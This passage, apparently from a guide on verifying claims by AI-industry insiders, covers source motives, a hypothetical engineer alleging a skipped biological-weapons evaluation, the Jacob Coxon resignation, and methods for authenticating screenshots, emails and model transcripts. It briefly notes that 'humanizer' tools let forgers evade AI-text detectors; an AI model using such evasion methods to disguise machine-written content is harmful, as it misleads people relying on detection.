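The gaps in Vanunu's knowledge were informative too. Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004) quotes a sworn statement in which Barnaby said that Vanunu had the knowledge one would expect of a technician "and no more". Barnaby was supporting Vanunu's attempt to lift restrictions on his travel, so he had a reason to play down how much Vanunu knew. Even so, if a technician had explained the physics of a warhead, the newspaper would have needed to ask who had taught him.

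The specialists still appear to have missed a mistake. The Sunday Times reported that Dimona made 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) gives two ways to calculate that figure from the transcripts. Vanunu had said that workers made nine small lumps of plutonium a week, called buttons, each weighing 130 grams. Over about 34.6 working weeks, that gives roughly 40 kilograms.

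He had also described liquid containing about 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre flowing through one unit at a standard rate of 20.9 litres an hour. If it flowed day and night for 242 days a year, the plant would produce only about 21 kilograms. He also mentioned much higher flow rates, but Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin conclude that the reactor probably couldn't have supported the larger figure. They suggest that some buttons contained plutonium from old weapons that Israel was recycling, which Vanunu wouldn't have known.

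So Vanunu may have counted the buttons correctly, but it was wrong to conclude that all the plutonium in them was new. Asking him "Could any of this material have come from somewhere else?" might have revealed the uncertainty even if he couldn't answer. The mistake did not undermine his main claim. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin report broad agreement that his information was genuine and consistent.

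Vanunu's account of things he hadn't seen is less certain. JCPA (2004), an Israeli policy institute critical of him, objected that much of what he said concerned areas he had no access to. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin agree that he couldn't enter the areas where he said Israel was enriching uranium with lasers and centrifuges. They think Israel's known expertise makes the claim more credible, but no public evidence confirms that Israel ran such a plant. A recipient can accept a source's account of what they saw and leave claims about what they didn't see unresolved.

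The long questioning was hard on Vanunu. Hounam says Vanunu became irritated with the journalists looking after him and upset about the delays, and began to go for walks alone. On one walk he met an Israeli agent posing as a tourist. She persuaded him to travel to Rome, where Israeli agents kidnapped him before the story appeared. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam writes that the newspaper's senior political columnist argued the day before publication that the story was probably a hoax, but the editor published it anyway. A quicker check might not have saved Vanunu, but recipients should tell a source how long their questions will take and avoid repeating them.

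A former safety tester from another developer could do for the engineer's claim what Barnaby did. The tester could ask how many times the software puts each question to the model, what happens if a machine fails halfway through, and who decides that a run is complete. The recipient can pass on these questions without telling the tester who will answer them. If the answers are consistent and match what someone who maintains the software would know, they support the engineer's account. They can't show what happened on the day of the release, just as the technically sound factory design Curveball described didn't make his story true.

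### The engineer's claim in parts

Suppose the interview produces these answers:

| Part of the claim | What the engineer says | How the engineer knows | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which test? | The longer of two biological-weapons tests, on a version that staff called the release candidate | Saw both names on the status page | Whether the company released that version or a later one |
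| Which clause requires it? | The section of the safety framework on biological risks | Heard it from a colleague and never read the section | Whether the section requires the longer test, and whether results from a related model can replace it |
| Unfinished on which date? | About two-thirds complete on the morning of 12 March, the day of the release | Saw the page and took the screenshot then | Whether the test finished later that morning, or a contractor had already completed it elsewhere |
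| Did managers know? | Yes, and they went ahead because a competitor was about to launch | Heard it at lunch from someone outside the release team | Almost everything |

The recipient can settle the second row by reading the framework. The first and third depend mainly on the company's records, so the engineer's direct observation is useful but not sufficient. The last row is a rumour, and the recipient should leave it out of the claim because the company could have broken its policy whether or not a competitor was about to launch.

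The recipient then writes a narrower version: "On the morning of the release, a status page showed the longer biological-weapons test about two-thirds complete on the release candidate." This is less dramatic than the original message but much easier to check. The interviewer reads it back and asks what is wrong with it. The engineer points out that the page counts all the questions the model has answered, whether or not anyone has marked them, so "two-thirds complete" should be "two-thirds of the questions answered".

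## Weighing the source's motive

The interviewer ends by asking about grievances and rewards. The engineer lost a promotion in January, holds shares in the company, donates to a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, and has a job offer from a competitor. A company spokesperson could use any of these facts to dismiss the whole report.

The recipient has to decide whether such motives make the claim less likely to be true or only affect what the engineer stresses and leaves out. A motive makes a claim less likely to be true only if it is more common among people who send false reports than among those who send true ones. Suppose 60% of people who send false reports have a grudge against their employer, compared with 40% of those who send true ones. If half of all reports are true, learning that the source has a grudge lowers the probability that the report is true from 50% to 40%, which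 is little reason to stop looking into it.

Those numbers are invented, but grudges are probably common among honest sources too, because retaliation can come before someone turns to an outsider, as it did for Krupski at Tesla. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of the 30 cases they studied. In half of the cases, the whistleblower had first told someone inside the organisation.

The engineer now claims only that a status page showed two-thirds of the questions answered on the morning of the release. Whether that is true barely depends on how the engineer feels about anyone. A grudge could lead someone to forge the page, but the recipient should check the screenshot anyway. Motive has more effect on the use of words like "deliberately", whom the source blames, and which facts the source leaves out.

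### What each motive can distort

The engineer's grievance is against the manager who refused the promotion, so the recipient should be most careful with anything the engineer says about what that manager knew or intended. It also helps to find out whether the engineer first complained before the refusal. An engineer who warned colleagues in November that the biological tests were running late can't have done so because of a promotion refused in January.

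A financial motive mostly distorts the amounts a source reports. A whistleblower who will receive a share of a penalty gains by exaggerating the scale of the wrongdoing, or by describing it as an offence that carries a reward. The engineer has little to gain this way, because SB 53 provides no reward for whistleblowers and a scandal would reduce the value of the engineer's shares. In other cases, the recipient should ask whether a newspaper, investor or lawyer has offered the source money, and check the figures that the payment depends on.

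Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to the SEC, is the only person in Beri and Baker's sample whose sole motive might have been financial. He had also worked for a competing investment firm. In his 2005 submission, he considered two explanations. He thought it unlikely that Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, which could have earned Markopolos a reward. He thought it highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and noted that reporting this would earn him no reward. Someone distorting the account for money would have called the first explanation more likely. The fraud continued for three years after the submission, and the SEC's inspector general later found that staff had doubted Markopolos partly because he was a competitor who might want a bounty.

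Statements that go against the source's apparent motive are worth looking for, because they are better evidence of honesty than anything the source says about their reasons.

Strong views are common among AI insiders, since many people take safety jobs because they already think the technology is dangerous. A recipient who excluded everyone with strong views would lose many of the people who understand the tests. The least reliable part of such a person's account is the inference from a fact to a danger, and they may also leave out reassuring facts. The engineer's first message mentioned one biological-weapons test, but it emerged in the interview that there were two. The shorter one may have finished weeks earlier with a good result. Asking "What did the company do properly here?" gives the engineer a chance to say so.

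The job offer raises the possibility of rivalry, which mainly affects comparisons. If the engineer says "no other developer would release like this", the recipient should find out whether the competitor finishes its own tests first. Teams within one company also compete for computing power and credit, so a safety researcher's description of the product team may need the same care.

Self-protection is easy to overlook in someone who looks like a victim. Beri and Baker found that 20–33% of the whistleblowers they studied had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told US authorities how the Swiss bank helped Americans evade tax, and UBS paid $780 million in 2009. Prosecutors said that he had held back his own dealings with his biggest client, and he went to prison, though his information about the bank later earned him a $104 million reward. The engineer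 maintains the software that runs the tests, so if the test was late because that software kept failing, the engineer has a reason to say that managers chose to go ahead without the test. A recipient should ask what the engineer's job was that week and what went wrong with the software.

Someone who wants attention may exaggerate their importance, so the recipient should check job titles, how close the person was to events, and words like "first" and "worst". Comparing the earliest version of the story with the latest also helps, because an account that grows with each audience is less reliable.

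Most sources probably have several motives and may not know which matters most. It is enough for the recipient to list the plausible motives and check the parts of the account that each could have distorted, without working out which is the main one.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker give the most relevant figures on how often these motives occur. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields.

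He coded each motive as present, absent or unclear, and preferred leaving a field empty to guessing. Whistleblowers have a reason to call themselves altruistic, so he compared several people's accounts and looked at what colleagues who stayed silent stood to gain or lose.

| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 (87%) | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 (33%) | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 (27%) | 22 | 0 |
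| Protection or anonymity | 8 (27%) | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 (3%) | 19 | 10 |

The motives overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100. As few as 7% of the whistleblowers may have acted for purely moral reasons. The share with a grudge could be as high as 63% if all the unclear cases had one. Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, so the share with a financial motive might be higher where rewards are available.

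The figure for moral motives is somewhat doubtful. Nobody in the sample counted as lacking a moral motive, which suggests that almost anyone who exposes wrongdoing would count as having one. Beri and Baker also don't mention a second person coding the same cases independently. They cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though their lawsuits could earn them a share of the money recovered. However, that study relied on the whistleblowers' own accounts of their motives.

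A third of these successful whistleblowers had a grudge, but the study can't show that grudges do no harm. People whose reports turn out to be false, including those with grudges, rarely get onto a list of notable whistleblowers. Mark Felt, the FBI official who secretly helped the Washington Post with its Watergate reporting, had recently been passed over for the job of FBI director, but he is famous because the scandal was real.

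Beri and Baker give a rough figure for how common grudges were among people whose reports were true, but none for people whose reports were false. A recipient needs both figures for the earlier calculation of how much a grudge should count. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful cases and leans towards famous ones. Their study does support the view that someone with a grudge can be right.

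### Do larger rewards bring worse reports?

If people invent or exaggerate for money, larger rewards should bring more bad reports. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez Cavazos tested this in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using cases under the False Claims Act. This US law lets a private person sue someone for defrauding the government and keep part of what the government recovers.

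The researchers used court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen. The result is evidence against the idea that paying people makes their claims worse, though a settlement doesn't prove that a claim was true, because companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial.

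The finding carries over only partly to AI insiders. A False Claims Act suit takes years, and the lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so they have a strong reason to refuse weak cases. Sending a tip takes almost no time or money, and two people sent the SEC thousands of them. Rewards are probably safest when the recipient pays only after confirming the claim and when a false report has consequences for the sender. A website that paid for documents on delivery would have neither protection.

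Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to pay more than the SEC's 10–30%, because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers. A review of experiments they cite found that rewards make people more likely to report, but it found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens their moral reasons for doing so.

### How the law treats motive

Whistleblower laws increasingly base protection on what the person believed, regardless of motive. The EU Directive protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. Its preamble states that their motives should be irrelevant to whether they receive protection. Someone who makes an honest mistake keeps the protection, but member states must provide for penalties against people who knowingly report false information, and for compensation to those harmed by it.

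British law used to protect whistleblowers only if they acted in good faith. In a 2004 case, an employee of a Derbyshire centre for unemployed people had accused her manager of misusing money. The employment tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed the allegations but found that she had made them out of personal antagonism, so she lost her protection. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Later that year Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry into the murders by the doctor Harold Shipman, recommended dropping the good-faith requirement.

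In 2013, Parliament replaced the good faith requirement with a requirement that the worker reasonably believe the disclosure to be in the public interest. Courts have since held that the public interest needn't be the worker's main motive. Bad faith can still reduce compensation by up to a quarter, and someone who goes to a newspaper can still lose protection if they did it for personal gain.

California's SB 53 uses a similar test of belief. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The engineer, who alleges that the company broke its own safety framework, would rely on the first condition. A colleague who fears AI in general would find it harder to meet either one.

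One good reason to leave motive out is that the public needs to know about an unfinished biological-weapons test whether or not the engineer dislikes a manager. Another is that a good-faith rule lets the employer turn a hearing about the test into one about the employee's character, and search years of emails for signs of resentment. People who know this may stay silent, especially if the company has already treated them badly.

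The argument for considering motive is that people need less evidence to believe what they want to be true, so a grudge can produce a sincere but poorly founded belief. Courts can ask whether the belief was reasonable, but that is hard for a judge to assess when the subject is an AI evaluation. An employee who expects to lose their job can also report a minor breach to make dismissal harder. Penalties for knowingly false reports don't deter someone who leaves out important facts, since every sentence they wrote may be true.

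Reasonable belief seems the better test for protection, because a good-faith rule can wrongly deny protection to people who reported something real. But these laws cover who deserves protection, not how much to believe an account, so a regulator that must protect the engineer regardless of motive can still check the engineer's statements about the manager more carefully than the rest.

### Jacob Coxon

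On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text and code. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of his thread. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words to sound sensible in the press.

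The thread had more than 100 million views within about a day, and critics soon turned to his background. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he sees himself as saying in public what researchers discuss in private, without revealing company secrets. His motive therefore matters more than the engineer's, because much of what he said can't be checked against a record.

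One criticism was that Coxon had hardly worked at Anthropic. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, writes that reports of his time there range from six weeks to four months. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that his equity would have vested after six. This fits his statement that he left two months too early to receive it. If he had left after six weeks, he would have been more than four months short. Four months is therefore the better figure, though it depends on his word, and only his contract or the company's records would prove it.

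The length of his stay matters less than his critics suggest, because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 and had about three years' experience at the two companies. He also claimed little inside knowledge of misconduct at Anthropic, though someone who wanted to damage the company could easily have claimed more. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what competition would make it do later. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, adds that he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

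His financial interests don't explain the warning well either. He gave up the Anthropic shares, which is evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right. He still owns OpenAI equity, and a scandal confined to Anthropic might increase its value, but he criticised both companies and called for a slowdown that would probably hurt both.

Goertzel, who leads his own project to build human-level AI, argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he entered the industry. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and parts of it regard advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. He cites a claim that a foundation that funds the movement gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, but calls the exact figure "online gossip". Even if the figure is right, a 2022 scholarship is weak evidence that anyone was directing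 Coxon four years later.

Goertzel's stronger point is that Coxon's fears are older than his access. The Hindustan Times profile supports this, reporting that a book about the risks of superintelligence helped shape his views while he was at school. A recipient should not treat his alarm as purely a reaction to what he saw inside the companies. But the profile also reports that a friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous, and that he stayed. That doesn't fit well with Goertzel's theory that Coxon took the jobs to change the companies from within. Goertzel accepts that the fears seem heartfelt.

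### What Coxon denied

The criticism most relevant to Coxon's candour came on 24 September, when the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been booking his interviews. The firm represents several prominent advocates of AI safety. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, a forum post by SmokingJoe (2026), reproduces the site's announcement, which paraphrases Coxon as having "insisted that he wasn't working with any third party organizations".

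RedState, a conservative site hostile to Coxon, quotes his Fox News interview on 9 September. Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all." RedState also reports that he told the Washington Post he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said he did this after posting it.

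Pirate Wires based its report on an email of 9 September, in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview, and on two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement. The email doesn't contradict the denial to the Post, because the firm sent it a day after the announcement. One source said the firm had booked Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm probably knew about the announcement in advance, though it could have learned of it from someone other than Coxon. The claim about Soares is more damaging than the email but has weaker support.

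The Fox answer is harder to defend. RedState takes "coming out" to mean the whole publicity campaign, and on that reading a firm booking his interviews would make "Not at all" false. Coxon may have thought Baier meant only the decision to resign and speak. But he has since said that, after deciding to leave, he sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, which is also inconsistent with his answer if "any third parties" is read broadly. The fairest conclusion is that the answer was at least incomplete and may have been false. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

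The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* calls the publicity a "premeditated media run". It reports that the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that Coxon's X account was less than a week old. This is good evidence that he planned the announcement. But a sensible adviser would also recommend planning to someone about to criticise two powerful companies, so it doesn't show that his warning was false.

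If Coxon misled Baier, the effect on his other statements depends on how much each relies on his word.

| What Coxon said | What else bears on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic team lead, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans | How many others believe this, and how soon they think it could happen |
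| Executives and senior researchers are more frightened in private than they sound in public | Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but that was a public statement | Who said what in private |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Coxon saw no safety compromises of this kind at Anthropic, but objects to the race itself | How much risk a responsible company may take |
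| Competition will force companies to cut corners | Later conduct could support or weaken it | When this would happen, and how anyone would measure it |

The first statement is almost as credible even if Coxon was evasive about his publicity, because Hubinger spoke for himself and still worked at Anthropic. But Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is only a few years away. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low. His agreement supports what Coxon said about researchers' beliefs, but those beliefs could be wrong even if both men are sincere.

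The second statement is weakened most, since outsiders have to rely mainly on Coxon's account of what executives and colleagues told him. A journalist could ask him which conversations he meant and look for others who took part. Until then, it would be reasonable to quote the claim as his and not base other conclusions on it.

Baier's question also shows how easily an interviewer can get an answer nobody can interpret. A recipient should ask the engineer separately who knew about the message before it went out, who helped to write it, who has offered help since, and whether anyone has paid or promised anything. If the engineer replies that a friend at the campaign group suggested the wording of the first message, that may explain why it sounded more dramatic than the interview. The recipient then notes the friend's role beside the claim and doesn't count the group as a second source if it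 later brings the same story.

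## Authenticating documents and technical records

A friend may have helped word the engineer's message, but much of the claim now depends on a screenshot of a status page. Even if the screenshot is authentic, the page may be inaccurate. After the US government released files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein, the investigative reporter Steve Eder told the German broadcaster DW that public records aren't necessarily "verified, true or accurate".

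### What an insider can offer

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can be false or misread | Best available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What a screen displayed at one moment | Someone altered the page first, or cropped out an explanation | The record behind the page |
| Chat messages | Who told whom what, and when | Someone changed a display name, or left out the rest of the conversation | The same conversation from another participant |
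| Email | That a particular organisation's server sent this text | Someone edited it while forwarding it | The signature in the raw message |
| Internal report | What a team wrote | It is invented, or a draft that nobody adopted | The version history, and a reading by someone who has written such reports |
| Test results | How a model scored under certain conditions | They come from another version, or from faulty marking | The model's raw answers and the settings |
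| Log | The order and time of events | Someone edited it, or the reader mistook the time zone | Another system's record of the same events |
| Model transcript | What a model wrote on one occasion | Someone typed it by hand, or chose it from hundreds of attempts | Running the same prompt on the same version |

Anyone who can open a web page can fake a good screenshot without AI. They can use the browser's built-in developer tools to change the words in their own window, then take a real screenshot of the altered page.

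Genuine records are also easy to misread. "We're skipping bio, right?" could be a plan, a joke or an alarmed question, depending on the messages around it. In a spreadsheet, "pass" beside the biological test might mean that the model met the safety standard or that it answered the dangerous questions correctly. Many servers keep their logs in Coordinated Universal Time, so an entry for 2 a.m. on 13 March records an event from the evening of 12 March in California.

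### Origin, metadata and hashes

The recipient's log already records when and how the file arrived. It should also record who made the file, on which device, and who has held it since, because any of these steps could have changed it. Messaging apps often compress pictures and remove their metadata (the information stored in a file about when and how someone made it), so missing metadata is normal.

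Metadata that survives can be useful but is seldom conclusive. On 3 May 2017, four days before the final round of France's presidential election, an anonymous user posted two documents that supposedly showed that Emmanuel Macron had an offshore company and bank account. Researchers and news organisations soon showed that both were fabricated. Jeangène Vilmer (2019), in *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*, reports that the Bulgarian investigative site Bivol examined the two PDFs and found that they were last modified at 10:27 that morning. The time is suspicious, but scanning a genuine old contract that morning could have left the same trace. Bivol also found traces of two professional Canon scanners, one costing more than $100,000, but acknowledged that a forger could have planted such details.

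When the file arrives, the recipient also calculates its cryptographic hash. A standard method called SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The recipient writes the string in the log. If the company later accuses a newspaper of doctoring the screenshot, the newspaper can recalculate the hash from the stored original and show that it matches the one in the log.

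If a file's hash matches the one recorded when it was received, the file hasn't changed since then, but it could have been altered earlier. A hash that the company made earlier is stronger evidence. For example, if the company's testing software stores a hash of every log when a test ends, a regulator can demand that hash and compare it with the hash of the insider's copy. A mismatch wouldn't prove forgery, because saving the file in another format also changes the hash.

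### What an email signature proves

Emails are often easier to authenticate than other documents because many mail servers sign what they send, using a system called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The server hashes the message's text and attachments, then uses a secret key to sign that hash together with details such as the sender, date and subject. It puts the signature in the headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the sending organisation publishes.

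A valid cryptographic signature on an email shows that it came from the sending organisation's servers and that nobody has altered its essential content, as Errata Security's *Yes we can validate leaked emails* (2020) explains. It doesn't show that the email's claims are true or who sent it, since a thief with a stolen password gets the same signature as the account's owner.

Checking an email's DKIM signature requires the raw message with its headers. A printout, a screenshot or text pasted into a new email won't work. A company's internal emails may have no signature, because they may never pass through a server that adds one. Companies also replace their signing keys, and an old signature is hard to check once the public key is no longer available. The organization screening the source should run the check on its own computer, because the headers usually include the address that received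 the email, which may be the source's.

Bloomberg's reporters ran into several of these limits in 2025, when they examined thousands of emails to and from Epstein. They could validate signatures on only about 45% of the messages from 2013 to 2022, and they didn't treat a failed check as evidence of fabrication. For other messages, they looked for verification methods that didn't yet exist on the date shown, and spot-checked whether the headers matched the format each email provider used at the time. *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) quotes their argument that such consistent records across two decades would be difficult to fake, though this argument doesn't apply to a single screenshot.

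Bloomberg News (2025) had four independent experts review its methods. It also found evidence that someone had deleted some of the emails. Deletions can make a collection misleading even if every message left in it is authentic.

### Names, dates and the company's own publications

The recipient can look for anachronisms in an AI company's documents too. If a screenshot supposedly from March uses a test name that the company introduced in June, the source needs to explain the discrepancy. The recipient should compare each document with the safety framework in force on the document's date, which may differ from the one now on the company's website. The recipient should also save dated copies of the framework and the system card early, in case the company revises them.

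A document's agreement with the company's publications is weak evidence that it is authentic, because a forger can read them too. A mismatch may be innocent, since staff often use internal names for models and tests. If the document contains a detail that the company publishes only later, such as the number of questions in a test, that would be much stronger evidence.

### Watermarks and content credentials

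Google's watermark exposed the badge in the food-delivery hoax as fake. Such watermarks are patterns in an image that people can't see but software can detect. Content credentials are signed records attached to a file, listing the device or program that made it and any later edits made in programs that support the system. A valid record shows where a file came from, but a camera can attach one to a photograph of a screen showing an altered page.

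A missing watermark doesn't prove that an image is genuine, because a forger may have used an image generator that doesn't add one or edited a web page in a browser. Content credentials are lost even more easily, because a screenshot of an image doesn't preserve them.

A watermark can also mislead, because an engineer who used a phone's AI eraser to remove a username might have added one to an otherwise genuine page. Some watermark checks also require uploading the image to the company that runs the detector, which is unacceptable if the disclosure is about that company.

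### How often detectors are wrong

Software that looks for signs of AI generation doesn't need a watermark, but it makes many mistakes on screenshots. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 10,000 real images containing text, most of them screenshots, and 10,000 AI-generated ones. Every detector classified fewer than 80% of the images correctly. The best caught 76.2% of the fakes but flagged 17.5% of the real images. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged only 2.6% of the real images but missed 62.2% of the fakes.

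Suppose one in ten screenshots that reach a recipient is AI-generated. If the best detector flagged a screenshot, the probability that it was AI-generated would rise from 10% to about 33%, and if the detector didn't flag it, the probability would fall to about 3%. The test included only images that AI had generated completely, so the 3% leaves out other forgeries. A real screenshot of an altered page would probably pass.

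Detectors also perform poorly on images from generators newer than those they were trained on. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors on pictures of people, objects and landscapes from 26 recent generators, and most were about as accurate as guessing. Their own detector, trained on pictures from the same generators, classified 88.5% correctly.

Photographing the screen might not make a fake any easier to detect. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on AI-generated versions of ordinary photographs and of photographed documents, such as receipts and book pages. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of the real images, the best caught 73% of the fake ordinary photographs but only 59% of the fake documents. *TextRich* (2026) found that detectors also had trouble with structured layouts, which would include most status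 pages.

Detectors of machine-written text do much better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Gemini mistook one of 9,687 human texts for AI writing, and Pangram mistook none. One coauthor works for Pangram, but *Synthetic Sources* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or its competitor GPTZero in a small check of 200 human and 200 AI texts.

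The results are much worse for texts that a person wrote and AI then edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve the prose of 642 academic abstracts. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the improved versions, depending on when the originals appeared, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. They then ran AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine-written text, and both detectors missed more than 96% of them. An honest engineer who followed AIWI's advice to disguise their style may therefore well get flagged, while a forger can escape detection by using a humanizer.

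The two detectors also disagree fairly often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. GPTZero classed 108 of those 500 as human. Both detectors have a "mixed" label, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found many more false alarms when it counted that label as AI use.

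Correctly identifying an internal report as AI-written reveals little about whether it is authentic, because staff at AI companies presumably use AI to write some of their reports. It makes more sense to ask who approved the report and whether anyone acted on it.

### Testing a claim on the public model

Outsiders can sometimes check a claim about a model's behaviour by testing the model. If an insider says the released model ignores one of its safety rules when the user writes in Welsh, a Welsh speaker could check this in an afternoon. Nobody can test the engineer's claim this way because it concerns what the company did. Asking the model wouldn't help, as it may invent an answer.

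If the test reproduces the behaviour, that is good evidence that the problem exists, but not that managers knew about it. A failure to reproduce it is harder to interpret. The company may have updated the model without changing its public name. The insider may have used a version without the public version's filters against dangerous answers, or with different hidden instructions or access to other software. The recipient should ask the insider for the exact version and settings, but shouldn't accept the model's weights to get around the problem.

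A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so whether a tester sees the behaviour depends partly on chance. If it occurs in 2% of attempts, someone who tries 50 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it. After 150 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A transcript can make the behaviour look more common than it is, because the insider may have tried 500 times and saved the worst answer. A screener can ask how many attempts there were and what happened in the others.

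The recipient shouldn't try to get instructions for a biological weapon out of the model. A government institute or another body that can handle the answers safely should run that test. The company may record even harmless prompts. Entering the insider's exact prompt could therefore help the company find the employee who first used it, so the recipient should use different wording.

### Showing the material to an expert

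A former safety tester could judge the engineer's screenshot without seeing the original. Before showing the tester anything, the recipient asks what a status page for a long test normally shows and how the software counts progress, so that the screenshot can't influence the answers. The recipient then shows the tester a redrawn version without the username, exact time or company name, and asks for a list of anything that looks wrong.

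The choice of expert can suggest which company the disclosure is about, for example if the recipient contacts three former employees of the same company. It's safer to begin with someone from another developer. The expert doesn't need to know that there is a source, let alone when the message arrived. The recipient should still ask whether the expert owns shares in the company the disclosure is about, has close friends there, or has signed confidentiality agreements that limit what they can discuss.

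Redrawing a page is necessary because the original may carry marks that identify whoever copied it. A company can give each employee a version with slightly different spacing or wording, or put a faint pattern behind the text. Redrawing removes hidden patterns but keeps differences in wording, so the recipient should also change the wording where the exact words don't matter.

In 2017 the news site The Intercept gave the US National Security Agency a copy of a secret report while preparing a story about it. According to the FBI's affidavit, the agency noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed the report. It found that six people had done so, and that only one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site from her work computer. She received a prison sentence of more than five years. A recipient who wants to check a document with the company should describe the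 relevant facts rather than share the copy. A short description is also safer to publish than a picture.

A source's writing style can also identify them. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of academic papers. The reviews had never been public, and the model had only their text and no list of candidates, but it correctly identified who wrote 55% of them. The risk is greatest for people who have published a lot. Another Claude model identified who wrote fewer than 2% of texts by people whose names it reported not recognizing at all. But an employer can also compare a text with years of its staff's messages, and the researchers found that rewriting a text with AI gives only partial protection. The recipient shouldn't quote the engineer's message at length, even without a name.

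### False pages among real ones

A large leak can be mostly authentic and still contain forgeries. On 5 May 2017, two days after the false bank documents appeared, hackers released 15 gigabytes of data stolen from Macron's campaign, including 21,075 emails. WikiLeaks said that evening that fabricating the whole collection wasn't economically feasible. This was a good argument that most of the collection was real, but it couldn't establish that any particular email was authentic.

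Jeangène Vilmer writes that the hackers found nothing incriminating and altered some of the messages. One false message contained a reminder to "buy c. for the boss", to suggest that Macron used cocaine. The leak also included a folder of papers from 2002 about a SIM card maker and a Lebanese-French businessman. Macron was a 25-year-old student at the time and had no connection to either, but the folder was called "Macron_201705", which implied that it held his files from May 2017. People on Twitter used the folder to suggest that he was arming the Islamic State. Checking whether the papers were authentic wouldn't have exposed this deception, because the false part was the folder's name.

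The campaign itself had also planted false material. Its digital chief, Mounir Mahjoubi, said that staff had created false accounts with false content to waste the hackers' time, and that some of those emails were in the leak, according to interviews quoted by emptywheel (2017). If the campaign sent a decoy from its own servers, the email could even have a valid signature. An AI company looking for a leaker could similarly leave a false document where only a few suspects would find it. An honest insider might then pass on a false document that really came from the company's systems.

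Checking a random sample gives little protection against a few false pages mixed in with real ones. If three pages out of 200 are false, someone who checks 20 at random has about a 73% chance of missing all three. The recipient should instead check every page that the story depends on, and check the most sensational ones most carefully. It should also find out separately where each of these pages came from, since a forger may add a single page to a genuine set.

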